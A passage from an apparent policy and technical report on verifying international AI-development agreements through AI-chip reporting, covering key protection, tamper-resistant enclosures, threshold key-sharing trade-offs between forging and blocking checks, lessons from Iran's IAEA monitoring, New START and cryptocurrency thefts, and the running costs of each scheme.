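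Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider key extraction the main security problem for chips that report their own location. In their 2024 paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they wrote that it was unclear how well Nvidia's H100 protected its private key. They judged that existing chips would probably not withstand attacks by the most capable governments. They expected more secure chips to take at least two more years, including the time the states would need to satisfy themselves that nobody had added a back door. In the meantime, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which is politically difficult but needs no new technology.

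Baker and colleagues are similarly doubtful about AI chips' built-in security features. Leading chips, including Nvidia's, lacked a separate region reserved for security functions, and makers have commercial reasons to put speed first. One hardware-security expert told them that whenever researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, they had broken it. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

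Baker and colleagues add that if the states don't trust the chip's designer, they have to generate the keys where the designer cannot learn them. The states also have to take away the designer's usual power to approve firmware, because the designer could otherwise send out an update that copied the subkeys to the host. The chip would have to stop accepting the designer's signature and accept one that the states control. Baker and colleagues think this is feasible because cryptographic systems commonly allow their operators to revoke keys.

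Most of these objections also apply to signatures. A host that extracts a chip's signing key can forge its reports as easily as one that extracts a MAC key, and a rigged update can copy either key. The sceptics are therefore objecting to reliance on any secret inside an AI chip. Baker and colleagues favour using several independent kinds of verification in response, including separate monitoring devices that both sides vet and programmes for whistleblowers. The monitoring devices could themselves hold the reporting keys. They could be simpler than an AI chip and come from suppliers that the states trust more.

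### Enclosures and shared control of updates

The most developed reply to the sceptics is a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" together in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip's inputs and outputs and sign statements about the chip's use. If anybody tried to break in, the enclosure would erase the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses. The design would be open so that every state could look for back doors.

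The same enclosure could protect MAC subkeys, and the processor could compute the tags. A host would then have to defeat the enclosure's sensors before it could attack the chip.

FlexHEGs also address the designer's control of firmware. Petrie and colleagues would let the parties decide who sets the processor's rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the processor accepts an update only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have authorised it. If loading, locking and reading subkeys all depend on firmware, an update should need at least as many approvals as the number of states needed to forge a report. Otherwise a smaller group could get the keys by approving a rigged update. The processor would check the approvals as signatures, which the states could make resistant to quantum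 computers by using a hash-based scheme such as LMS.

An open design does not prove that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie would have staff from each major bloc present at the production sites at all times, under camera surveillance. They would also lock manufacturing equipment to the approved design where possible and have someone other than the manufacturer test each processor. For states that cannot agree on one processor, they suggest using two, one from each bloc, and having the device shut down if the outputs differ. Nested enclosures from different blocs could protect the pair.

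Two processors would suit a MAC particularly well. The American and Chinese processors could each hold only their own bloc's keys and add their own tags to the report, much as each side supplied its own device in Simmons's chain for test-ban monitoring. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's factory to keep its keys secret. Since the tags would differ, the device would have to compare the reports instead. This works best for separate keys, because under a 2-of-3 rule states from different blocs would share some of the subkeys, and one bloc's processor would have to hold them.

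The enclosure is harder to duplicate or check than the processor's logic. Scher and Thiergart worry that one party could build a weakness into it and use that weakness to extract the keys. Aarne and Petrie accept that the science of physical defences is less established than cryptography, and that the states may need to develop a new design together. They expect inspectors would at first have to check randomly chosen devices for tampering, because the enclosure might not stop an attacker with unlimited access.

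Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that shows signs of tampering sufficient for verification alone, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. A host could still steal one key and forge reports until the next inspection. The states would then have to discard that chip's reports back to the last inspection it passed. An enclosure that erases the keys when someone tampers with it avoids this, if it works.

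Even with a manufacturer's full cooperation, the new hardware would take time to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEGs would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier AI development. Adding components to existing chips would be quicker, but they might be easier for an attacker to detach. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that early versions may have to compromise on security.

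### Why every chip needs its own key

Some keys will probably leak however well they are protected, so the states should limit what a thief gains from each. Every Clipper chip held its own key and a "family key" common to all the chips. Anyone who extracted the family key from one chip could have read the serial number attached to every Clipper call. But to decrypt a call, they would also have needed the individual key of a chip used in it.

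If every AI chip has different subkeys, a host that wants 10,000 chips to report a false location has to open all 10,000. A laboratory that opens one chip a day would need 27 years, compared with one day if all the chips shared a key. Dividing the key among the verifying states does not make this attack harder, because opening a chip exposes all its subkeys.

Each chip must also have a different key. CHIPS Alliance warns manufacturers to consider whether factory equipment could put the same secret into several devices. A host with two chips that share a key could keep one in a declared data centre to answer location checks and use the other in secret. When the states load the subkeys themselves, they can make sure that they never load the same ones into two chips.

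Separate keys also limit the damage from a theft at the factory, provided the states bring only the subkeys for the current batch. A spy who copied every state's list could forge reports for that batch but not for the next. If the states discovered the theft, they could stop accepting tags from that batch and send inspectors to those chips instead.

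## How many states it takes to forge a report or to block a check

However safely a key enters a chip, the verifying states can together forge the chip's reports, because the key that checks a MAC tag can also make one. Splitting the key only sets how many states must act together to do either. Requiring more states makes forgery harder, but it then takes fewer states to block a check by refusing to take part.

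### The trade-off for one jointly held key

Suppose n states share one key so that any t of them can use it together. To check a report without outside help, a group of t states must compute the correct tag and compare it with the chip's. The group could also compute the tag for a report it had invented, so any t states can forge one. Cryptographers call a keyed function shared in this way a *distributed pseudorandom function*, and *sAVSS* (2018) defines it as one that t of the n holders must cooperate to evaluate. That definition covers evaluating the function either to check a report or to forge one.

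The checks stop when fewer than t states are willing to help. If n − t + 1 states refuse, only t − 1 remain, which is one too few. The number of states needed to forge and the number needed to block therefore always add up to n + 1:

| Rule | States needed to forge | States needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

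With multiparty computation, the software reveals only whether a tag is valid, but t states that all want to forge can still run different software that reveals the tag. The blocking figure is a best case. In a three-state protocol that stops when it detects cheating, as Symphony does, one state can halt a check, although two can still forge. A shared HSM does separate checking from forging, since one state can check alone but changing the software takes all five cards. However, the states then have to trust the device, and its host can seize it.

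With only two rivals, A and B, no rule can prevent both forging and blocking. If A cannot forge a report alone, it cannot check one alone either, so B can block the checks by doing nothing, and vice versa. Adding more states does not remove the problem if they all join one side or the other, because either one camp can check, and therefore forge, without the other, or each camp can block the checks.

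Adding a neutral state C and requiring any two of the three states to cooperate prevents either rival, A or B, from forging a report or blocking a check alone. But A and C together can forge a report that incriminates B, so B's safety depends entirely on C, and both rivals have a reason to bribe C or spy on it. More generally, if up to c of the n states might conspire, the number required to cooperate, t, must be at least c + 1 to prevent forgery, and n − t must be at least c to prevent blocking. The treaty therefore needs at least 2c + 1 states, which means three if one state might cheat and five if two might.

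Giving each state its own key avoids the trade-off between forgery and blocking, because no coalition can fool or block a state outside it, but it provides no joint verdict. A chip with enough room could attach five separate tags and one joint tag, 96 bytes in all. A state could then prevent an official finding by blocking the joint check, but every other state would still know privately whether the report was genuine.

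### When three of the five are allies

The formula does not account for alliances between states. Suppose A, B and C are allies, and D and E form a rival bloc. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the allies can forge any report about chips in D or E. D and E can neither forge a report nor block a check, because either would take three states, so for them the arrangement is no better than giving the allies the whole key.

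Raising the threshold to four would stop the allies from forging unless D or E helped them, but any two states could then block. A more precise rule could count blocs, requiring two of the three allies and at least one of D and E for each check. This rule would take only four subkeys, whereas a 3-of-5 or 4-of-5 rule would take ten. Each pair of allies would hold one subkey in common, and D and E would both hold the fourth. Any two allies would then have all three of their bloc's subkeys between them, and either D or E could supply the output from the fourth.

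| Rule | Who can forge | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | Any three, including A, B and C | Any three |
| Any four of five | A, B and C with D or E; or D and E with two allies | Any two |
| Two allies and one of D and E | Two allies with D or E | Two allies, or D and E together |
| Two allies and both D and E | Two allies with D and E | Two allies, D alone, or E alone |

The third rule also tolerates lost connections better than 4-of-5. If A and D both lose their connection, B, C and E can continue the checks, whereas under 4-of-5 the checks would stop. The third rule's weakness is that the allies can forge a report with only one defector from the smaller bloc. The last rule removes that weakness by giving D and E a veto each.

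Any rule that requires consent from both blocs lets each bloc block checks of evidence against its own members. If a genuine report shows that D has moved its chips to a forbidden laboratory, D and E can refuse to help check it. No other way of splitting the key would prevent this, because if A, B and C could check the report without D and E, they could also have forged it. The parties have to decide whether they fear forged reports or blocked checks more, or find neutral states that both blocs trust with the deciding share.

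### The recordings Iran kept

In two nuclear arms control cases, a party withheld information about itself, as a host state might. The cases are therefore better evidence of the consequences of missing information than of how key custody would work.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring by the IAEA. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out the deal, but agreed that the agency's cameras could keep running while the recordings stayed in Iran. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes how the storage media were placed under seals from both the agency and Iran's atomic energy organisation. This resembled a 2-of-2 rule, because the agency could not view the recordings without Iran, and Iran could not open them without breaking the agency's seal. According to Crisis Group, Iran's envoy said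 the agency would not get the memory cards until Iran resumed implementing the deal.

The arrangement, meant to let the agency catch up later, began to fail within months. An incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj in June 2021 damaged some of the monitoring equipment and destroyed data, and that September Iran refused to let inspectors in to install new cameras. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the agency removed all 27 cameras and the other equipment it used to monitor the deal. The IAEA's 2022 report under the same title warned that the agency might be able to bridge an interruption of three to four weeks, but that a longer one would require much stricter measures.

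Cameras returned to some workshops in Esfahan about 11 months later. The agency had still not seen the recordings by then, according to the IAEA's 2023 report, and would have to confirm that they were complete, accurate and unaltered if it ever received them. Even good recordings would not cover the months when nothing was recorded. The agency concluded that it could not restore its unbroken record of Iran's centrifuges, which it calls "continuity of knowledge", and would have to start from a new baseline. The IAEA repeated in its 2025 report that the loss was permanent.

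Far worse disruption followed for other reasons. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the inspectors withdrew, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says the agency could give no information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the United States threatened further attacks, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

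Chip reports should leave the host state immediately. If every state stores its own copy of each report and tag, a custodian that refuses to help can delay the check but cannot destroy the evidence, and the states can check the stored reports when a quorum returns. But if the verdict comes 11 months late, a forbidden training run may already have finished. If the host also stops the chips from reporting, the states cannot recreate the missing reports.

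### Russia's suspension of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. It stopped inspections, the twice-yearly exchange of data, and regular notifications about the location and status of its weapons, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's main limits and continue announcing ballistic missile launches.

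The United States responded by withholding its own detailed data, although it published its totals in May 2023 with Russia's column marked as not provided, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) noted. On 1 June it stopped sending Russia most notifications about missiles and launchers, according to The Washington Times (2023).

Doubt about Russia's compliance began before the suspension, because inspections had already lapsed. Russia declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the limit. The Arms Control Association reported that the US government thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of that year but could not tell whether it had stayed under all year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a later assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the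 limits for another year without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Retaliation of this kind would be especially damaging if the states held a key jointly. Under a 2-of-2 rule, a state that refuses to help check reports about its own chips also loses the ability to check its rival's. Under a 3-of-5 rule, joint checks can continue after two withdrawals but not after a third. With separate keys, a state that withdraws stops only its own checking, though it could still switch off reports from the chips it hosts.

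### Custodians who fail together

A threshold protects a key only if the holders fail independently. Two cryptocurrency thefts show how easily nominally separate holders can depend on one another.

The Ronin network, built for an online game, required five of nine validators to approve a withdrawal. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the game's maker, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. In November 2021 the Axie DAO, which ran a fifth validator, let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 attackers were therefore able to obtain all five approvals by breaking into Sky Mavis's systems alone. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency, together worth roughly $625 million according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*.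 The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a hacking group based in North Korea.

Sky Mavis said afterwards that it would require eight of nine approvals (Fortune, 2022). That would have made theft harder, but any two validators could then have blocked every withdrawal, and a company with four of the nine keys could have done so alone. Ronin also began adding validators, with a long-term goal of more than 100.

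At the exchange Bybit, the approvers were separate people, and the theft was larger, at $1.5 billion (FBI, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Bybit required at least three signers, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). But all of them relied on the same outside platform to approve transfers, as the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes. Attackers compromised that platform and got the signers to approve the theft unknowingly.

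If each of five states has an independent 5% chance of losing its share to a spy, the chance that at least three do is about 0.12%. If all five also run the same software, and the spy has a 1% chance of finding a way into it, the overall risk rises to about 1.1%, almost ten times as high. Raising the threshold above three would barely reduce that risk.

Allied governments are likely to share suppliers, networks and intelligence. A small state might also let a larger ally run its server, which would put two shares in one place, as the forgotten permission did at Ronin. Each state would do better to write or at least compile its own software, and the treaty could make any permission to act for another state expire automatically. Rivals are less likely than allies to share systems, which is another reason to require both blocs.

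Ronin's operators took six days to notice the theft, and noticed only because a user could not withdraw funds. A forged chip report takes no money from anyone, so a compromise could go undetected for years. States therefore need a way to limit how long a stolen key share remains useful.

### Refreshing shares and replacing a state

States that hold Shamir shares of a polynomial key can refresh them by adding shares of zero, a technique called proactive secret sharing. Each state should deal its own random shares of zero, so that nobody knows the total change. A spy then has to steal t shares between one refresh and the next.

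The same method can replace a member. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the secret was 17 and the shares of A, B and C were 22, 27 and 32, with remainders taken after division by 101. Suppose C leaves and D takes its place:

1. A deals shares of zero on the line 15z, and B on the line 25z. They send nothing to C. A's share becomes 62 and B's becomes 6.
2. D will hold the height of the new line at position 4, which equals three times B's share minus twice A's.
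3. A and B agree on a random number, say 10. A computes −2 × 62, which leaves 78, adds 10 and sends D 88. B computes 3 × 6 = 18, subtracts 10 and sends D 8.
4. D adds the two and gets 96, its share. The random number cancels out, and because of it, D cannot work out A's share or B's.

C's old share no longer fits the new ones, but if A secretly kept its old share, the two old shares together still give the key, (3 × 22 − 32) / 2 = 17. The chip's key has not changed, so any t old shares from the same period will reveal it for as long as the chip runs. Refreshing protects honest states against a spy who collects shares slowly, but not against members who keep copies of their old shares.

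Refreshing also lets any group of states large enough to forge a report expel the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, A, B and C could refresh their shares without sending anything to D and E, whose old shares would then not work with the new ones.

Subkeys cannot be renewed without changing the chip. If E leaves a 3-of-5 group, it keeps its six subkeys and can still forge a report with any two members. The remaining four can still check reports, but any two of them can now block a check, instead of the three needed before. They can restore the old number by giving E's six subkeys to a new member, F. Two other members hold copies of each subkey, so F can compare the copies it receives. E and F then count as one state towards the three needed to forge, because they hold the same subkeys. *Pivot* (2026) works towards a shared keyed function with refreshable shares, using isogenies, which are maps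 between elliptic curves, but treaty parties that chose MACs to avoid specialised mathematics would gain little from it.

Once t old shares or a full set of subkeys may have escaped, only a new key in the chip restores security.

### What a failed check proves, and to whom

A valid tag shows that a report came from either the chip or a group able to forge the tag, but anyone can produce an invalid one. A check can fail because the host altered the report, the chip is faulty, the cable corrupted a bit, or a custodian lied during the check, so a failure does not show that the host broke the treaty. The sensible response is to send a fresh challenge, and to send inspectors if the failures continue.

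The states that took part learn more than anyone else. Each knows whether it followed the procedure, and if the states committed to their contributions beforehand, they may be able to identify a liar. An arbitrator hears only what they announce. If the arbitrator is confident that at most two of the five would lie, three matching announcements are enough, since at least one must come from an honest state. If A, B and C are allies, they may lie together, so the arbitrator also needs a matching announcement from D or E.

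A framed host's one useful defence is to show that its chip answered the same challenge with a different report. If that report also has a valid tag, either the chip signed two answers or a group of custodians forged one. This discredits the accusation but does not clear the host. The defence works only if the host sent the genuine report to every state on time and enough states will help to check it.

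When a check produces no result, the states learn only that someone has not cooperated. In January 2026, for example, the IAEA wrote to Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted. That is weaker than concluding that Iran had diverted some. The US government found Russia in breach of New START while judging that Russia was probably within the warhead limit at the end of 2022. A chip treaty could similarly make it a breach to miss a deadline for submitting a report or for doing a custodian's part in a check. Anyone with a copy of the log could see that a deadline had been missed, without holding any part of the key.

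## What each scheme costs to run and what must keep working

Missed deadlines can count as treaty breaches only if members can afford a system that meets the deadlines. Each of the five approaches needs computers, staff, secure rooms and a way to get keys into new chips. No government has run such a system, so a cost estimate has to start from a model.

### Ten million chips reporting every hour

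The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. That total includes retired chips and chips that are not yet running, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. Most of the underlying estimates have a range of about a factor of two.

Suppose five states cover 10 million chips, leaving out older and weaker models, and each chip reports once an hour. That makes 240 million reports a day, or about 2,800 per second. If each report is 1,000 bytes, each state receives 240 gigabytes a day, which a 25-megabit connection could carry. The whole test-ban monitoring network carries 36 gigabytes a day, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

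The approaches add different amounts of data:

| Approach | Added to each report | Added per day | Sent by each state to the others per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | 80 bytes | 19 gigabytes | None |
| Subkeys, 3-of-5 | 16 bytes | 4 gigabytes | 92 gigabytes |
| Multiparty computation, CMAC with AES-256 | 16 bytes | 4 gigabytes | 264 gigabytes (three-state protocol) |
| Shared HSM | 16 bytes | 4 gigabytes | 13 gigabytes, to the HSM |
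| Hash-based signatures (LMS) | 1,020 bytes | 245 gigabytes | None |
| Delayed key release (TESLA) | 48 bytes | 12 gigabytes | None |

Storage is also cheap. Each state can derive the chips' keys from a few master keys, and a register with 100 bytes per chip takes up one gigabyte. Five years of reports take up about 440 terabytes, which fits on roughly twenty large hard disks.

### Where computing speed matters

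With separate keys, a state can check every report using about 1% of one processor core. Under a 3-of-5 rule with subkeys, each state derives six subkeys and computes six partial tags for every report. This takes about 33,000 short operations per second, which one server can easily handle.

Of the schemes, multiparty computation comes closest to a measured limit on speed. At the speed MAESTRO reached on its simulated long-distance connection, three servers could check about 2,170 reports per second, roughly a fifth fewer than needed. A second set of servers or a faster connection would close the gap. Five states would have to exchange more messages than three, and there are no comparable measurements for five. But even twenty servers per state, at $20,000 each and replaced every five years, would cost each state less per year than one engineer.

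An HSM that checks 1,000 reports per second would take 19 days to get through a week's reports, so keeping up would require three HSMs. Starting a single HSM once a week no longer works at this scale.

Checking an LMS signature takes about 3,300 hashes, so each state would need a few processor cores. The chip's supply of signatures is a tighter limit. A chip that signs once an hour would use up its 32,768 signatures in 3.7 years. That is slightly less than the median of 3.9 years that Epoch AI found between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, and many chips stay in use for longer. A chip could instead sign each day's 24 reports with a single signature. That would reduce the signature data to 10 gigabytes a day and make the supply last 90 years, but the states couldn't check the reports until the end of the day.

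### Staff and secure rooms

The cost of people and buildings is harder to estimate. HSM makers seldom publish prices, ICANN does not break down its root-key costs by ceremony, and no rival states jointly guard a key site that could serve as a price reference. Suppose, in round numbers, that an employee costs $200,000 a year, a guarded server room with power and audits $1 million a year, an HSM $50,000, and a private line between two capitals $60,000 a year, and that all the hardware lasts five years. One round-the-clock post takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,750 of them.

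| Approach | People | Staff | Rooms | Equipment and lines | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | 20 | $4 million | $5 million | $0.1 million | $9.1 million |
| Subkeys | 40 | $8 million | $5 million | $0.7 million | $13.7 million |
| Multiparty computation | 50 | $10 million | $5 million | $1.1 million | $16.1 million |
| Shared HSM | 50 | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million | $13 million |
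| Hash-based signatures | 20 | $4 million | $0.5 million | Under $0.1 million | $4.5 million |

With separate keys, four people per state are enough, because a failure at night affects only that state's checks. With subkeys, each state staffs one post around the clock and employs three engineers. Multiparty computation adds two engineers per state to maintain the software. The shared HSM has two sites in different countries, and every state keeps an official at both at all times. Its equipment budget covers 100 identical devices, so that the states can pick some at random and dismantle others. With hash-based signatures, checkers have no secret to guard, so an ordinary server room at $100,000 a year is enough.

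The totals depend far more on the assumed staff figures than on the assumed hardware prices. Doubling the price of all equipment and lines would add at most $1.1 million a year, while doubling salaries would add up to $10 million.

The CTBTO has a 2026 budget of $139.3 million, counting a euro as a dollar, and had 325 staff at the end of 2025. That is about $430,000 per employee, including the upkeep of stations in places such as Antarctica and Diego Garcia. The four MAC approaches in the model cost between $260,000 and $455,000 per employee, so the model's assumptions are at least plausible. The IAEA is harder to compare because it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, by its own count, and much of its work consists of sending inspectors to nuclear plants.

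Even multiparty computation would cost only $1.60 per chip per year. Epoch AI estimates that the main AI chips on sale in late 2025 cost about $4,000 to $43,000 each.

### Ten million new chips a year

Getting keys into new chips could cost more than checking the reports. Epoch AI's shipment table totals about 2.7 million chips for the third quarter of 2025, which is probably a little high because Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a later cut in its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2. Still, 10 million chips a year is a reasonable round figure. Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

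At Clipper's rate of 120 chips an hour, ten stations working round the clock could load one state's keys into 10 million chips a year. Five states would need fifty stations and 250 people, which would cost $50 million a year. If a modern loading device took three seconds per chip instead of thirty, the cost would fall to $5 million a year. A shared HSM loads only one key per chip, so it would need a fifth as many stations, plus observers from each state. With signatures, the factory's test equipment can read the public keys, and the states need only witnesses. Keeping one witness from each state there round the clock would cost $5 million a year.

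Agreeing on where this work happens may be harder than paying for it. Nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC, mainly from its plants in Taiwan, so a few loading sites could cover most of the supply. But Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and might object to the arrangements for posting Chinese officials there. Huawei's chips, about 6% of the 2025 total according to Epoch AI, come from a separate manufacturing chain, so American officials would need access to plants in China.

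Inspections would probably cost the most. If one chip in 1,000 is rigged, the $90 million sample of 3,000 chips is equally likely to include a rigged one whether there are one million chips in total or ten million. The states would have to pay for inspections under any of the five approaches, including signatures.

### Registers, clocks and software

Every approach depends on an accurate register of chips. An unregistered chip never has to report, however carefully the states divide its key. Market estimates are too unreliable to fill the gaps. Epoch AI's correction for Trainium2, for example, lowered the count from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. Registration has to start at the factory, and the states have to update the register whenever a data centre repairs, sells or scraps a chip. They should also compare copies regularly, because if one state's copy lists a chip as scrapped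 and another's lists it as active, they will disagree about whether its failure to report is suspicious.

Clocks matter less, because most schemes rely on fresh challenges and the states need only agree on deadlines to within a few seconds. The exceptions are TESLA and timed location checks, whose landmark servers must measure milliseconds accurately.

Software updates are easiest with separate keys and signatures, because each state can update its own checking program when it likes. States that use multiparty computation must switch to a new protocol version together, after each has examined the code. Changing the shared HSM's software requires all five cards. Updating is slow even for an organisation that controls its own software. The CTBTO, for example, installs the latest release of its station software only on newly deployed computers, partly to reduce the number of versions in use.

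The equipment also needs constant maintenance. In 2025 more than 130 of the CTBTO's stations needed maintenance or technical support, and the organisation made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to. For a shared HSM, the spares have to come from the same randomly selected batch as the devices in use, so the states must buy them at the start. If they ordered a spare after a breakdown, they would again have to trust its maker.

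Late payments can do as much harm as broken parts. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, compared with 93 to 95% the year before. In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union shared a concern that the CTBTO's frozen budget for 2026 and 2027 would affect the upkeep of its monitoring network. If five states split their costs equally and one stops paying, the joint budget shrinks by a fifth.

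### What a day's outage does

An outage on the checkers' side mostly just delays the checks, as long as the chips keep answering fresh challenges and every state keeps storing the reports. Equipment that can handle c times the normal load clears the backlog from a one-day outage in 1/(c − 1) days while keeping up with new reports. Three HSMs that each check 1,000 reports per second have only 8% spare capacity, so they would need more than 12 days. Six would need 21 hours.

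Losing the ability to send challenges is worse. A chip could go on writing reports, but a report that answers yesterday's challenge shows only that the chip wrote it some time after that challenge. A host could fly the chip to another country and bring it back before the challenges resume. The gap would matter less for reports on use if the chip keeps a running total, because the next report would include any work done during the gap. A one-day gap is also only about 1% of a three-month training run.

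Outages on the host's side are the most troublesome because the verifying states cannot easily tell a real power cut from a false claim of one. The CTBTO wants its communication links to be available 99.5% of the time, but in 2025 they were available 96.6% of the time. Extended power cuts and site maintenance caused most of the shortfall, and without the affected sites the figure was 99.6%. If AI chips were reachable only 96.6% of the time, 340,000 of the 10 million would be unreachable at any moment, and even at 99.5%, 50,000 would be. Frontier AI projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, so the chips for one project could go unnoticed among those that are normally unreachable.

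The states therefore have to look at where the silent chips are. Fifty thousand silent chips spread across a thousand data centres are probably an ordinary maintenance problem, but the same number in one building would need an explanation. The treaty could require an inspection whenever more than a set share of one site's chips stays silent for a day. A failure of the American links would silence about seven million of the chips in the model if they were distributed between countries like the world's AI computing capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of that capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

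### Checking a sample

The states can store every report and check only some of the tags. They would choose the sample at random after every state had logged the reports, so a host could not know in advance which reports it could safely alter. If they checked 1%, the joint check would handle 2.4 million reports a day instead of 240 million.

A sample this small would still catch large-scale cheating. If a host alters the reports of 1,000 chips for one hour, the sample has about a one in 23,000 chance of missing all of them. If it alters only one chip's reports, the states have a 21% chance of noticing within a day and an 82% chance within a week.

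Computing was already cheap, so the 99% saving there matters less than the saving in staff. The states could run their checks at fixed times, and multiparty computation would take about 18 minutes a day at MAESTRO's long-distance speed. If this let each state replace its round-the-clock post of five people with two people, the annual cost would fall from $16.1 million to $13.1 million.

A shared HSM would save more. It could check a week's sample in under five hours and stay switched off the rest of the week. If each state then needed two officials instead of ten, the cost would fall from $13 million to about $5 million. This relies on the device keeping its master key encrypted while it is off, and on guards at the sites, whose pay is included in the cost of the rooms.

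### Using the joint check only for disputes

The states could also run fewer joint checks if each chip had room for a tag per state and a joint tag. Each state would check its own tags every hour, and the states would use the joint tag only when they disagreed or needed an official verdict. If one report in a million led to a dispute, they would run 240 joint checks a day, though the true number would probably be much lower.

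Running separate keys and multiparty computation side by side all year would cost about $20 million, assuming they shared rooms. Keeping the multiparty computation on standby with ten people, instead of running it continuously with fifty, would reduce the total to about $12 million. A standby HSM would need cheaper equipment, but a quorum might take days to reach it.

A system nobody uses may turn out to be broken when a dispute arises. One state may have missed a software update, or a custodian may have lost a card. A rigged chip could also send good separate tags and a bad joint tag for years without anyone noticing. The states could guard against both problems by running the joint check on a small random sample of reports every week. This weekly check would use the same staff and servers, and mixing disputed reports into the sample would keep an accused host from learning which of its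 reports were under suspicion.

The table compares the approaches when they check every report. The recovery time is how long each approach takes to clear the backlog after a one-day outage, assuming the keys have survived. If a state loses its only copy of a master key and the chips cannot accept another, it can never resume its separate checks.

| Approach | Computing load | Staff for five states | Main points of failure | Recovery time |
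|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | About 1% of a processor core per state | 20 | A state's own server or master key, which affects only that state | About 15 minutes |
| Subkeys, 3-of-5 | One server per state | 40 | Three states offline; logs that disagree | About an hour |
| Multiparty computation | Two servers per state for a three-state protocol, perhaps twenty for five | 50 | Links between states; mismatched software; in some protocols, any one state | About two days with two sets of servers |
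| Shared HSM | Three devices in all, plus spares | 50 | Seizure of a site; too few cards to restart; no trusted spare | 21 hours with six devices, over 12 days with three |
| Hash-based signatures | A few processor cores per state | 20 | The chip's signature counter; for TESLA, its time signal | One to two hours on a 32-core server |
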